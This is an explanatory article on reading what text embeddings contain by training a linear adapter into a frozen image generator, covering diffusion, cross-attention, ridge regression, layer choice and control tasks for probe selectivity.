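# Reading a text encoder through a frozen image generator with a linear adapter

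## What is a text embedding, and how does an image generator use it?

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into one or more vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. These vectors are the text embedding. Researchers want to know what embeddings contain because a system that receives only the embedding can't use any information about the text that the embedding has lost. People can't read this from the numbers directly, since the embedding of "a red cube" has no entry marked "red". One way to inspect an embedding is to turn it into pictures with an image generator. A researcher takes a trained text-to-image model, leaves its weights unchanged, and trains only a linear map from the encoder's vectors to the vectors that the model normally receives as its prompt. The researcher then looks at the pictures the model produces.

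### From text to vectors

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary usually contains roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Common words are mostly single tokens, and other words are split into several. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, give the example of "cube", which becomes "cu" and "be". They estimate that the tokeniser of T5, a widely used encoder, splits about 32% of the words in the captions of MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

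Each token starts as a fixed vector from a lookup table. The encoder's layers then mix these vectors by self-attention, which computes each new vector as a weighted average over the sequence. The last layer still outputs one vector per token, called a per-token embedding, but the vector at "cube" may now contain some information about "red". To represent the whole text with a single vector, called a pooled embedding, engineers either average the token vectors or take the output at one chosen token.

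The information in a text encoder's vectors depends on the task the encoder was trained on. For CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, computes one vector for every image and one for every text, and compares every image with every text by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. The text's vector is the output at a special end-of-text token, passed through one further linear map. This training favours whatever in a caption helps to distinguish its picture from the others in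 the batch, and puts little pressure on the encoder to keep anything else.

T5 was trained only on text, so if its vectors reflect anything about how things look, that information came from written descriptions. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) took about 750 gigabytes of cleaned web text, deleted 15% of the tokens at random, put a marker in each gap and trained the network to supply the missing tokens. In their example, they remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", and the network has to produce those words from the rest of the sentence.

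Large language models learn from text more simply, by predicting the next token. In Aboulalaâ's description, the network compresses everything before position t into one vector h, then scores each candidate token by the inner product of h with that candidate's own vector. Such a model has no separate encoder whose output a generator could use, so engineers take vectors from inside it. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026), for instance, uses the final-layer vectors of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Because the model is trained to predict the next token, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so in "a red cube" the vector at "red" contains nothing about the cube. CLIP's text encoder has the same restriction, as *STEDiff* (2026) points out, but T5's encoder does not.

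### From noise to picture

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models or close relatives of them. In training, the computer blends an image x with random noise ε of the same size to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where a sets the noise level, from an almost clean image when a is near 1 to almost pure noise when it is near 0. The denoising network receives the blend, the noise level and the vectors of the image's caption, and outputs an estimate of ε. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise, then repeatedly has the network estimate the noise and removes part of it, often for a few dozen steps.

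*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved this process from pixels to a compressed version of the image. A separately trained network shrinks the image's height and width, for example by a factor of eight, from 512 × 512 pixels to a 64 × 64 grid. The denoising happens on this smaller grid, and a decoder then expands the result. Stable Diffusion, the open model family built on this work, is the running example below.

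The text enters through cross-attention, which operates in several layers of the denoising network and at every step. From each position on the image grid the layer computes a query vector, and from each prompt vector it computes a key and a value, in every case by multiplying with a learned matrix. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the output is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

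where d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between one query and all the keys into positive weights that add up to 1, so each grid position receives its own weighted mixture of the values. *A-STAR* (2023) displays these weights as maps over the picture. For a prompt with a cat and a bird in it, the map for "cat" covers the part of the image where the cat is, and the map for "bird" covers the bird.

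In the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion, the prompt vectors come from a CLIP text encoder, which the developers froze while they trained the image model. This is the generator's native encoder. It takes up to 77 tokens and outputs 768 numbers for each, according to *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026). Shorter prompts are padded to 77, so every prompt reaches the generator as a table of 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) describes the order as a start vector, the vectors of the prompt's own tokens, an end-of-text vector, and then padding. A prompt of five tokens leaves 70 places for padding. Kim and No also point out that CLIP's training directly optimises only the end-of-text vector, yet Stable Diffusion uses all 77.

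The prompt space of Stable Diffusion is the set of all such tables, the vast majority of which no sentence would produce. The probing method depends on the fact that cross-attention can process any table of the right shape, whether or not it came from CLIP, and the generator will still produce an image.

Two further settings affect what a picture shows. One is guidance. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, explain the usual version, in which the developers withhold the caption from a share of the training examples, 10% for instance, so that the same network can also estimate noise without any text. When generating, the computer makes both estimates and combines them as

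w · (estimate with text) + (1 − w) · (estimate without text)

At w = 1 the formula uses only the estimate with text. At w = 8 it takes eight times that estimate and subtracts seven times the estimate without text, which pushes the picture well past where the text alone would have moved it. Saharia and colleagues found that higher weights improve the match between image and text but lead to highly saturated, unnatural pictures. Guidance can also make a faint trace in the prompt vectors conspicuous in the image, which matters to anyone using pictures as evidence about an embedding.

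The other setting is the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise. A new seed with the same prompt gives a different picture, perhaps with another viewpoint or background. Because one prompt can produce many different images, careful studies generate more than one. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran each of 140 prompts with 50 seeds on each of four generators to find which features of a scene kept recurring. This produced 28,000 images.

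Newer generators vary both the text encoder and the way its output enters the image model. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of design choices in text-to-image models, describes two main ways for the text to enter: some models keep cross-attention, while others join the text and image vectors into one long sequence and run attention over all of it. The study also traces a move in text encoders from CLIP to T5, and then to large language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5-XXL with two CLIP encoders. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 uses T5 for the per-token vectors and CLIP for a single pooled vector, as Greenberg worked out from its public code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025). Its successor pairs the image model with a Mistral vision-language model of 24 billion parameters, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2*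 (2025), although the small "klein" version uses a Qwen3 language model. The generator in *Lens* (2026) takes its text features from GPT-OSS, an open language model with 20 billion parameters.

### Probes, and why anyone would want a picture

A probe is a small model trained to test what information can be read from a representation. It is usually a linear classifier that takes a frozen encoder's vectors as input. To test whether an encoder's pooled embedding records the colour of the object in a sentence, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the encoder and labels each with one of ten colours. For each colour k, the classifier computes a score, wₖ · e + bₖ, from the embedding e, and picks the colour with the highest score. If e has 768 numbers, training sets only 7,680 weights and ten offsets. The researcher then tries the classifier on sentences outside the training set. Accuracy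 well above chance means that the embedding contains the colour in a form that weighted sums can extract.

This method can reveal information that nobody would notice by looking at the numbers. For example, Spingarn and colleagues could accurately infer a token's position in the sentence from its embedding alone.

A classifier can only detect what its builder chose to look for, so one trained on ten colour labels only gives information about colour. For a sentence such as "two dogs asleep under a green bench", a researcher would need separate classifiers for the number of animals, their species, their posture, the colour of the bench and what is under what, each with its own labelled examples. A picture shows all of these together, without anyone having to choose them in advance. It can also reveal a mistake nobody thought to look for, such as a cricket bat when the sentence was about the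 animal.

This completeness also has a drawback. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues note that a language model can describe several ways a value such as success might look, whereas each generated image has to show one specific scene. A picture of "a successful person" includes clothes and a room that the phrase never mentioned. Some of these details come from the generator prior, which is what the generator tends to draw when its input leaves something unspecified.

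### The three-part design

Reading an encoder through pictures takes three components. The target encoder is the text encoder under study, and it need not have had anything to do with images. The frozen generator is a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights nobody changes during the study. Between them sits the linear adapter, a matrix W and an offset b that carry a target-encoder vector e into prompt space:

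p = We + b

If the target encoder outputs 1,024 numbers per token and the generator expects 768, then W has 768 rows and 1,024 columns, and the whole adapter has 787,200 trainable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise one of several possible losses and leaves the rest of the chain unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues report that many generators already pass their text features through a linear layer to match the width of the image network. In FLUX.1, Greenberg shows, this layer converts each T5 vector to 3,072 numbers. Such a layer is part of the generator and receives input from its native encoder, whereas the probe attaches an encoder that played no part in the generator's training.

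More published work resembles this arrangement than matches it exactly. *The Weight Is Over* (2026) fits a small translator to the already trained FLUX.2 klein, so that an embedding model already on a user's device can replace the four-billion-parameter encoder, and recovers much of the original quality. Like the probe, it uses a substitute encoder and a trained translator. However, it aims to make image generation fit on consumer graphics cards, so its translator has to be small but does not have to be linear.

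The design is attractive as a probe because a correct picture suggests that the embedding held the content shown. The adapter and the generator have the same weights whatever the text, and the researcher can keep the starting noise the same as well, so information about a particular sentence reaches the generator only through its embedding. If the sentence is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the picture shows both objects in the right colours, the natural conclusion is that the embedding recorded both objects, both colours, and which colour went with which object.

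## How is the linear adapter built and trained?

The adapter's formula, now with h in place of e for the target encoder's vector and c in place of p for the prompt vector, is

c = Wh + b

Mathematicians call such a map affine. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, includes a routine for training one between two parts of a model, such as a block of the text encoder and a block of the image network. The formula doesn't specify whether h stands for a token or a whole text, which of the generator's 77 prompt vectors to replace, what to train against, or which layer of the target encoder to read.

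### One matrix for every token, or one map for the whole prompt

If the target encoder outputs a vector for each token, the adapter can apply the same W and b to all of them. With the sizes of the earlier example, 1,024 numbers in and 768 out, W has 786,432 weights. W processes each token separately, so it can't move information from one token to another. If the target encoder recorded the colour of "a red cube" only in the vector at "red", the mapped vector at "cube" won't contain it, and the generator has to connect the colour to the cube. Because W reduces 1,024 numbers to 768, it also discards information, so changes to h along at least 256 independent directions don't affect c.

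A pooled embedding is a single vector h, but the generator takes 77 vectors. The adapter therefore has to produce the whole table of 59,136 numbers from h, which requires 59,136 × 1,024 = 60,555,264 weights and 59,136 offsets. This amounts to applying 77 separate matrices to h. The pooled map need not discard any direction of h, but its extra size makes it more likely to overfit, or learn chance patterns in the training captions.

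The pooled map also has a harder task, because it must use h to put each word in the correct row, and "cube" may be the third word in one caption and the ninth in another. If a weighted sum of h's entries can't recover the word order, the map minimizes squared error by filling each row with an average of the words that might appear there. A muddled picture may then result from this layout problem even when the embedding recorded the objects well.

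### Tokenisers that disagree

Two encoders often split the same sentence into different tokens. T5 splits "cube" into "cu" and "be", so if the native tokeniser keeps the word whole, one native vector has two target vectors. This matters when training requires matched pairs.

One solution is to use only the tokens that both vocabularies share. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between the input vectors of different language models. They converted every vocabulary entry back into text and paired the entries whose text was identical. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B-IT shared 82,663 tokens, while Gemma and the older Phi-2 shared 44,975. Their study involved no image generator, and it matched lookup-table vectors, which are the same in every sentence. The output vectors that a probe reads depend on the surrounding words, so a researcher has to pair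 them within one sentence, for example by matching tokens that end at the same character. If one tokenizer splits "cube" into "cu" and "be", this rule picks the vector at "be". That suits a language model that processes text from left to right, because its vector at "cu" doesn't depend on the rest of the word.

No pairing is necessary when the generator draws the picture. Cross-attention averages over the prompt vectors, so the mapped vectors can go into the table in any order without changing the output. Any information about word order has to be inside the vectors. However, a word that the target encoder splits into three pieces will take up three entries in the average.

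### The vectors after the last word

In a short prompt, the end-of-text vector and the padding fill most of the table. In the older versions of Stable Diffusion, putting the mapped vectors in the word positions and filling the rest with the native vectors of an empty prompt could erase information that the target encoder supplied.

The evidence comes from swap experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) in *Magnet*. They computed the native vectors of a phrase such as "blue apple" with and without the colour, then swapped parts of the two tables, always keeping the vector at the colour word. When they replaced only the vector at "apple" with its colourless version, the colour still appeared in the picture. When they instead replaced the end-of-text vector and all the padding, the generator drew realistic objects but ignored the colour if it was unusual for the object,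 as with a blue apple or a black sheep.

In a further test, Zhuang and colleagues divided the end-of-text vector and the 73 padding vectors into three groups. The colour appeared in the image when the first group, the end-of-text vector and the first 23 padding vectors, came from the coloured phrase. In the other two arrangements, green was faint and red was invisible. They conclude that the padding gradually loses the colour. But these swaps always moved the end-of-text vector together with some padding, so they can't show how much the padding contributes by itself.

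*Padding Tone* (2025) examined padding in six generators, using 500 prompts and ten seeds for each. Its method replaces chosen vectors with "clean" ones from a prompt made only of padding. In Stable Diffusion 2, replacing the padding with clean vectors barely changed the pictures, and keeping only the original padding produced pictures that hardly matched the prompt. Padding held usable content in two models whose developers had trained the text encoder for image generation. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the text encoders put little information into the padding, but text and image vectors pass through attention together, and the image network writes information into the padding positions as it denoises.

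The two studies are easier to reconcile if much of the colour in the Magnet experiments came from the end-of-text vector. *Padding Tone* reports that in Stable Diffusion XL, this vector and the vectors of the prompt's words are strongly linked to the main parts of the picture. Versions of Stable Diffusion may also differ, since Zhuang and colleagues' attention maps for version 1.4 show late padding vectors active over the apple.

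For a probe built on Stable Diffusion 1.x, it is therefore safer to fill the end-of-text and padding positions with mapped vectors too. One way is to train a second matrix that maps the target encoder's pooled vector, or the vector at its last token, into those positions. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, this adds another 786,432 weights. The start vector needs no training. No token comes before it, so CLIP's text encoder gives it the same value for every prompt, and the researcher can copy it.

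### Training against the native encoder

In the training method that takes less compute, the researcher runs the same captions through both text encoders and finds the W that best predicts the native vectors from the target vectors. This method uses neither images nor the generator.

Suppose there are n matched pairs. The target vectors form the columns of a matrix H, with 1,024 rows and n columns, and the native vectors form the columns of G, with 768 rows and n columns. Subtracting the average column from each matrix removes b from the problem. What remains is to minimise

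‖WH − G‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero:

2(WH − G)Hᵀ + 2λW = 0

W(HHᵀ + λI) = GHᵀ

W = GHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The offset is b = ḡ − Wh̄, where ḡ and h̄ are the average columns subtracted at the start. HHᵀ is 1,024 × 1,024 regardless of the number of captions, so it can be inverted almost instantly. The same formula gives the pooled map, except that G has more rows. Each of the pooled map's 59,136 outputs has its own 1,024 weights, all computed with the same inverse.

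This formula gives the best linear prediction of the native vectors, but the frozen model also has to be able to use the predicted vectors. Kielian and colleagues replaced Gemma's input vectors with vectors mapped from another language model and changed nothing else. With least squares, which is the formula above with λ = 0, vectors from Qwen gave 77.48% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense. Gemma's own vectors gave 78.73%. A map restricted to rotating the vectors placed almost as many tokens nearest to their proper counterparts (97.59%, against 97.80% for least squares), yet Gemma's PIQA score fell to 53.86%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An adapter can therefore score very well when its output is compared with the native vectors and still produce input that the frozen model can't use.

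Least squares predicts the part of a vector that it can and leaves the rest at the average, so the mapped vectors are also too short. In the Qwen experiment, the typical mapped vector had 65% of the correct length. Stretching every vector to Gemma's average length raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, from 53.45% to 56.40%. In an image generator, short vectors weaken the text's effect on the image, because halving a prompt vector halves both its key and its value in cross-attention. Smaller keys spread the attention weights more evenly over the prompt, and smaller values add less to the image.

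Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation*, had a similar problem when they connected the language model Baichuan2-7B to Stable Diffusion XL. They first trained their adapter, a four-layer transformer, to match the direction of CLIP's vectors. When they added a penalty for differences in length, the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well picture and prompt agree, rose from 0.2242 to 0.2312. Multiplying all of a linear probe's outputs by one constant keeps the probe linear, because the constant can be absorbed into W and b. Giving every vector the same length, as Kielian and colleagues did, is nonlinear because it divides each vector by its own length.

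The regression also limits what the pictures can reveal. Suppose one number z in the target vector encodes who is chasing whom, so that it separates "the dog chases the cat" from "the cat chases the dog". Suppose also that the native encoder doesn't encode this, and that z is unrelated to everything else in h. Then z doesn't help to predict any entry of G. With enough captions, the columns of GHᵀ and W that correspond to z go to zero. z then has no effect on the adapter's output, and both sentences produce the same kind of picture even though the target encoder distinguishes them.

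Because the adapter is trained by regression, it passes on only information that helps predict the native embeddings. If the picture shows a dog chasing a cat, and reliably changes when the sentence does, the target encoder must have supplied the difference. If the picture stays the same, the cause may just as well be that CLIP doesn't represent the difference.

### Training through the generator

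A researcher can avoid this restriction by training on images. The loss is the one that trained the generator in the first place, except that the prompt now comes from the adapter:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, a, Wh + b)‖²

Here x is the caption's compressed image, ε and a are the noise and its level as before, and ε_θ is the denoising network with fixed weights θ. Training averages this error over many captioned images, noise samples and noise levels.

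To improve W, the computer has to find out how the error would change if the prompt changed. It runs the denoising network forwards to get the error, then works backwards through all its layers to the prompt vectors. For the shared matrix, the gradient is

∂L/∂W = Σⱼ (∂L/∂cⱼ) hⱼᵀ

with one term for each mapped token j. Training takes a small step against this gradient and repeats. There is no closed formula, because the denoising network is nonlinear, and every step requires a pass in both directions through a network that may have close to a billion weights.

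This route doesn't need native vectors, so differences between the tokenisers don't matter. It also makes the pooled map easier to learn, because the image loss is the same whichever row a vector is in, whereas regression penalises a correct vector in the wrong row.

The main gain is that content missing from the native encoder can affect the picture. If z encodes which animal is chasing the other, and the training images show the correct animal in front, then using z lowers the error. This works only if some setting of the prompt vectors makes the frozen generator draw that difference. The content must also be visible, because a denoising loss doesn't train the adapter to transmit details that no image shows, such as the tense of a verb or the name of a street.

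Kielian and colleagues provide some evidence from speech recognition that a very simple adapter can learn from error sent back through a frozen model. They connected the frozen speech encoder of Whisper-Small to Gemma, a frozen language model, using one matrix with normalisation steps before and after it, and trained the matrix and normalisation steps this way. On clear recordings, the system got 2.98% of words wrong, compared with 4.05% for Whisper's own decoder. However, the normalisation means the adapter is not strictly linear, and transcribing speech is a different task from drawing a scene.

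In the second stage of their training, Tan and colleagues used the denoising loss to update both the adapter and the image network. This suits a product, but in a probe it would let the generator adapt to the target encoder, so the pictures would no longer show what a fixed generator can extract from the embedding.

Training on images also makes the results harder to interpret. If most training captions that mention a beach belong to sunny photographs, W can learn to map "beach" to an input that makes the generator draw a blue sky, even if the target encoder represents nothing about weather. The bias b can also pick up the typical style of the training images.

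The two routes can also be combined. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) connects a diffusion model's features to a network that scores images, using the closed-form least-squares map as the starting point for a nonlinear connection. A probe could likewise start from the ridge solution and train further with the denoising loss, while keeping the map linear. A detail that appears only after the second stage may be something the native encoder lacked, but it might equally be a pattern learned from the training images.

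In either case, the training texts should resemble the sentences the researcher wants to test. Kielian and colleagues trained a speech adapter for one language model, then tried to use another linear map to transfer its outputs to a second model. When they fitted that map on outputs of the same speech adapter, the best pair of models had an error rate of 3.22%. When they fitted it only on vocabulary entries or text, all 628,167 transcriptions had error rates of at least 50%. Speech and text differ more than two kinds of sentence do, so an adapter trained on photo captions probably won't fail this badly on other prose. Still, there is little assurance that an adapter trained only on captions like "a dog on a beach" will work on sentences like "the smaller of the two cubes is behind the sphere".

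### Why working systems use larger adapters

*Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov, 2023) describes GILL, a system close to the regression version of the probe. Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov froze the language model OPT-6.7B and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and trained a connection between them on 3.3 million captioned images. They added eight special tokens after each caption, and a four-layer transformer turns the language model's vectors at those tokens into 77 prompt vectors. The loss for this part is the squared distance between these prompt vectors and the ones that Stable Diffusion's own text encoder produces for the same caption. Training doesn't use the generator, and it took two days on two graphics cards.

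GILL differs from a linear probe in more than its transformer. Koh and colleagues also trained the input vectors of the eight special tokens, so training influenced what the frozen language model wrote at those positions. They did, however, test a plain linear layer in place of the transformer, and their figures are the most direct evidence of what linearity costs in this setting:

| Connection to Stable Diffusion | FID on captions (lower is better) | Similarity on stories (higher is better) |
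|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 15.50 | 0.500 |
| Three-layer network without attention | 15.33 | 0.502 |
| Transformer encoder | 16.30 | 0.605 |
| GILL's transformer with learned queries | 15.31 | 0.641 |

FID measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. The linear layer nearly matches the full system's FID on ordinary captions, but FID is a poor test of whether each picture shows what its caption describes. The second measure compares the real last image of a five-part story with the picture the system generates from all five captions and the first four images. The linear layer does much worse on this measure. Koh and colleagues report that it couldn't handle more complex prompts.

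The three-layer network is nonlinear but hardly improves on the linear layer, while both transformers do much better. Attention lets an adapter combine information from several tokens, which may have mattered more than nonlinearity. The story test also uses much longer inputs than a typical probing experiment, where the input is one sentence. It gives a reason to expect trouble with long inputs, but doesn't show how a linear map would do on a short prompt like "a red cube and a blue sphere".

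Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about linear layers in *LDGen*, which replaces T5 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in an existing image generator. They say it is challenging to align language-model features with T5 or CLIP through linear layers because the encoders' output spaces differ so much. They multiply the language model's vectors by a small coefficient to bring them into T5's numerical range, then pass them through a three-layer transformer. They trained this transformer on about 80 million texts, with a loss that combines squared error and cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned the image model on 24 million captioned images, so the generator did not stay frozen.

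Neither system is a linear probe. Their designers wanted good pictures from every prompt, and a larger adapter helps produce them. A probe's pictures can be ugly as long as their content changes reliably with the text.

### Which layer to read

A language model with 32 layers has 33 possible versions of h for each token, counting the initial lookup vector. The last layer is probably a poor choice for models trained to predict the next token, even though it is the obvious one.

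In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained 27 generators with twelve text encoders. They varied only the text vectors, keeping the architecture, the 46 million training images and the training recipe fixed. In every generator, a trained linear layer converted each text vector to 1,024 numbers before cross-attention. For the language model Mistral-7B, that layer has 4,194,304 weights. They then had GPT-4o score, from 0 to 1, how well the pictures matched 1,600 demanding prompts.

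| Vectors from Mistral-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lookup vectors | 0.375 |
| Layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.710 |
| Last layer | 0.675 |
| Average of all layers | 0.731 |
| Average of all layers after normalisation | 0.769 |

The differences are large compared with the random variation of about 0.003 or 0.004 that Wang and colleagues report. They suggest that late layers specialise in predicting the next token, while the middle layers hold a more balanced representation of meaning. T5, which was trained to fill gaps in text, scored 0.741 with its last layer and gained almost nothing from averaging.

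Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAN-TED*, write the best-performing combination as

h = (1/N) · Σᵢ LayerNorm(hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the token's vector at layer i and N is the number of layers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. In many language models the vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so a plain average mostly reflects the last layers, and normalising first gives each layer a similar say.

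The *GRAN-TED* study compared the normalised average with each of the last two layers for 18 existing encoders. It used a text-only benchmark in which the task is to identify, from the encoder's vectors, the one statement that agrees with a caption. The average beat both layers for every encoder except InternVL3-9B, where the difference was a tenth of a percentage point. A multilingual relative of T5 improved from 44.60% to 51.41%, so Wang and colleagues' result for T5 may not hold for the whole family.

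Li and colleagues also trained a weight for each layer. In their image generators, the weights were still changing after 200,000 steps, and the results were slightly worse than with equal weights. Freezing the weights after an initial period improved the results.

These scores don't predict how a linear probe would perform, because each of Wang and colleagues' generators was trained for 800,000 steps on its own encoder's vectors, while a frozen generator can't adapt to a new encoder. The layers might also rank differently, since the best layer for a frozen generator is the one a matrix can bring closest to CLIP's vectors. Still, Mistral's last layer gave worse pictures than its middle layers even with generators trained for it, so bad pictures from a last-layer probe are weak evidence that the model as a whole lacks the content.

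Ridge regression takes little compute, so a researcher can fit a separate adapter to each of the 33 layers, compare their errors on captions outside the training set, and then generate pictures for the most promising ones. The guidance weight should stay fixed throughout, because Wang and colleagues found that it could affect the score even more than the choice of encoder.

If the target encoder is the generator's own, no adapter is needed. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) passes an intermediate layer's output through the encoder's final normalisation and directly into the image model, and gets clear pictures for most layers.

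A picture made from the average of 33 layers shows what Mistral computes somewhere in those layers, though each layer may hold only part of it. To find out what information about a text a search engine or an image model could extract from the embedding it receives, the researcher has to probe that exact embedding, even when another layer would give better pictures.

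## What does a linear map show that a larger adapter would not?

A larger adapter usually gives better pictures, but it can also do processing that the pictures make us attribute to the encoder. Suppose the target encoder records only the words and their order. With enough training captions, a deep transformer adapter could learn to match each colour to its noun in "a red cube and a blue sphere" and pass the result to the generator. The picture would be correct even though the encoder had only copied the text.

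A linear map can rotate and stretch the directions along which the encoder's vectors vary, drop some of them and mix others. It can't compute a property that depends on how two features combine. Take a vector with two entries: x is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and y is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. Suppose the adapter has to output 1 for a red cube or a blue sphere and −1 for a red sphere or a blue cube, which is the product xy. A linear map needs numbers u, v and k for which ux + vy + k = xy in all four cases:

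u + v + k = 1 (red cube)

−u − v + k = 1 (blue sphere)

u − v + k = −1 (red sphere)

−u + v + k = −1 (blue cube)

Adding the first two equations gives k = 1, and adding the last two gives k = −1, so no such map exists. A small nonlinear network can compute xy. If a linear adapter outputs xy, the encoder must already have computed it.

This argument covers only the adapter. The generator is also a deep nonlinear network, and it may combine "red" and "cube" after receiving them separately. But because it is frozen, it can't learn a new decoding rule for the target encoder. A correct picture therefore shows that one linear map can bring the encoder's vectors into a form this generator can use. It doesn't show that every property in the picture has its own direction in the embedding.

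Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, measured how much a flexible map can achieve by itself. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then have Kristi give something to someone, so the language model should continue with "Juana". They trained a map that converts the model's internal vectors to new coordinates, and reserved some of those coordinates for which person does the giving. They then copied the reserved coordinates from one sentence into another, mapped the result back and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

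With an eight-layer nonlinear map, this worked almost perfectly at every stage of training in a 410-million-parameter model, even when the weights were still random and the model couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The experiment didn't involve an image generator, but it is strong evidence that a flexible enough map can find structure in a network that has learned nothing.

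### Linear maps can memorise too

If there are few training captions, a linear map can also produce perfect results from a worthless encoder. Suppose an encoder flips two coins for each caption and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. It assigns (1, 0) to "a red cube", (0, 1) to "a blue sphere" and (1, 1) to "a green cone". In one entry of the prompt vector, the native encoder has the values 4, 1 and 7 for these captions. The adapter must satisfy

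w₁ + b = 4

w₂ + b = 1

w₁ + w₂ + b = 7

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives b = −2, so w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 3. The fit is exact, although the coin flips contain nothing about shapes or colours. If the targets were 7, 4 and 1 instead, b = 10, w₁ = −3 and w₂ = −6 would also fit them exactly. But the first adapter fails on a fourth caption. If that caption's coins come up (0, 0), the adapter outputs −2 whatever the caption describes.

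If an encoder produces d numbers per vector, least squares can fit any targets exactly for up to d + 1 captions, unless the caption vectors are affinely dependent. For a pooled embedding of 1,024 numbers, the limit is 1,025 captions. Each entry of the prompt table has its own weights, so the map can reproduce all 59,136 entries exactly. When one matrix serves every token, each token counts as a training pair, so about a hundred ten-word captions are few enough for an exact fit. With a small ridge penalty, the fit is no longer exact but stays close.

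A linear map can fit less of the training data by chance as the number of captions grows. If each of n captions is given a random vector of d numbers, least squares explains on average a share d/(n − 1) of the variation in the training targets. With d = 1,024, this is about 10% for 10,000 captions and 1% for 100,000. Testing on captions outside the training set reveals the remaining chance fit, because the random vectors don't help to predict the targets for those captions.

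An encoder that gives each word a fixed random vector can still pass a test on new captions. With 1,024 numbers per vector and only a few hundred common words, a matrix can map the random vector for "dog" to CLIP's vector for "dog", and this mapping will also work in sentences that weren't in the adapter's training data. The resulting picture of a dog shows that the encoder distinguishes "dog" from other words, but not that it represents anything about dogs.

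### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave their probes a second task with random answers to measure how much of a probe's success could come from this kind of lookup. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary, so if "dog" drew a verb tag, it counted as a verb in every sentence. A probe can only do this task by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

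They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older text encoder:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real task, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The larger nonlinear probe also learns nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. But the ordinary linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, so linearity reduces memorisation without preventing it. Restricting the matrix to rank 10, so that it uses only ten combinations of the input numbers, improves selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to reduce overfitting by switching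 off random units during training, didn't reliably help the nonlinear probes.

An adapter outputs prompt vectors instead of tags, so its control task needs random prompts. A researcher could pair every noun in the training captions with another noun of similar frequency, such as "dog" with "bridge" and "beach" with "spoon". The target encoder still receives "a dog on a beach", but the adapter has to reproduce the native vectors of "a bridge on a spoon". The pairing, the number of captions and the ridge penalty stay fixed.

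Selectivity is then the share of the real adapter's pictures that show the named object, minus the share of the control adapter's pictures that show the assigned substitute. If the real adapter scores 85% and the control scores 80%, lookup explains most of the real adapter's success. If the control scores only 30%, the encoder's vectors probably make the true pairing much easier to learn than an arbitrary one.

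Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words it saw in training. Leaving some words out of the training captions therefore gives a sharper test. Suppose no training caption mentions a zebra, and the generator still draws a striped, horse-like animal for "a zebra in a field". The adapter can't have memorised the word, so the encoder must place "zebra" in a useful position relative to the words the adapter learned.

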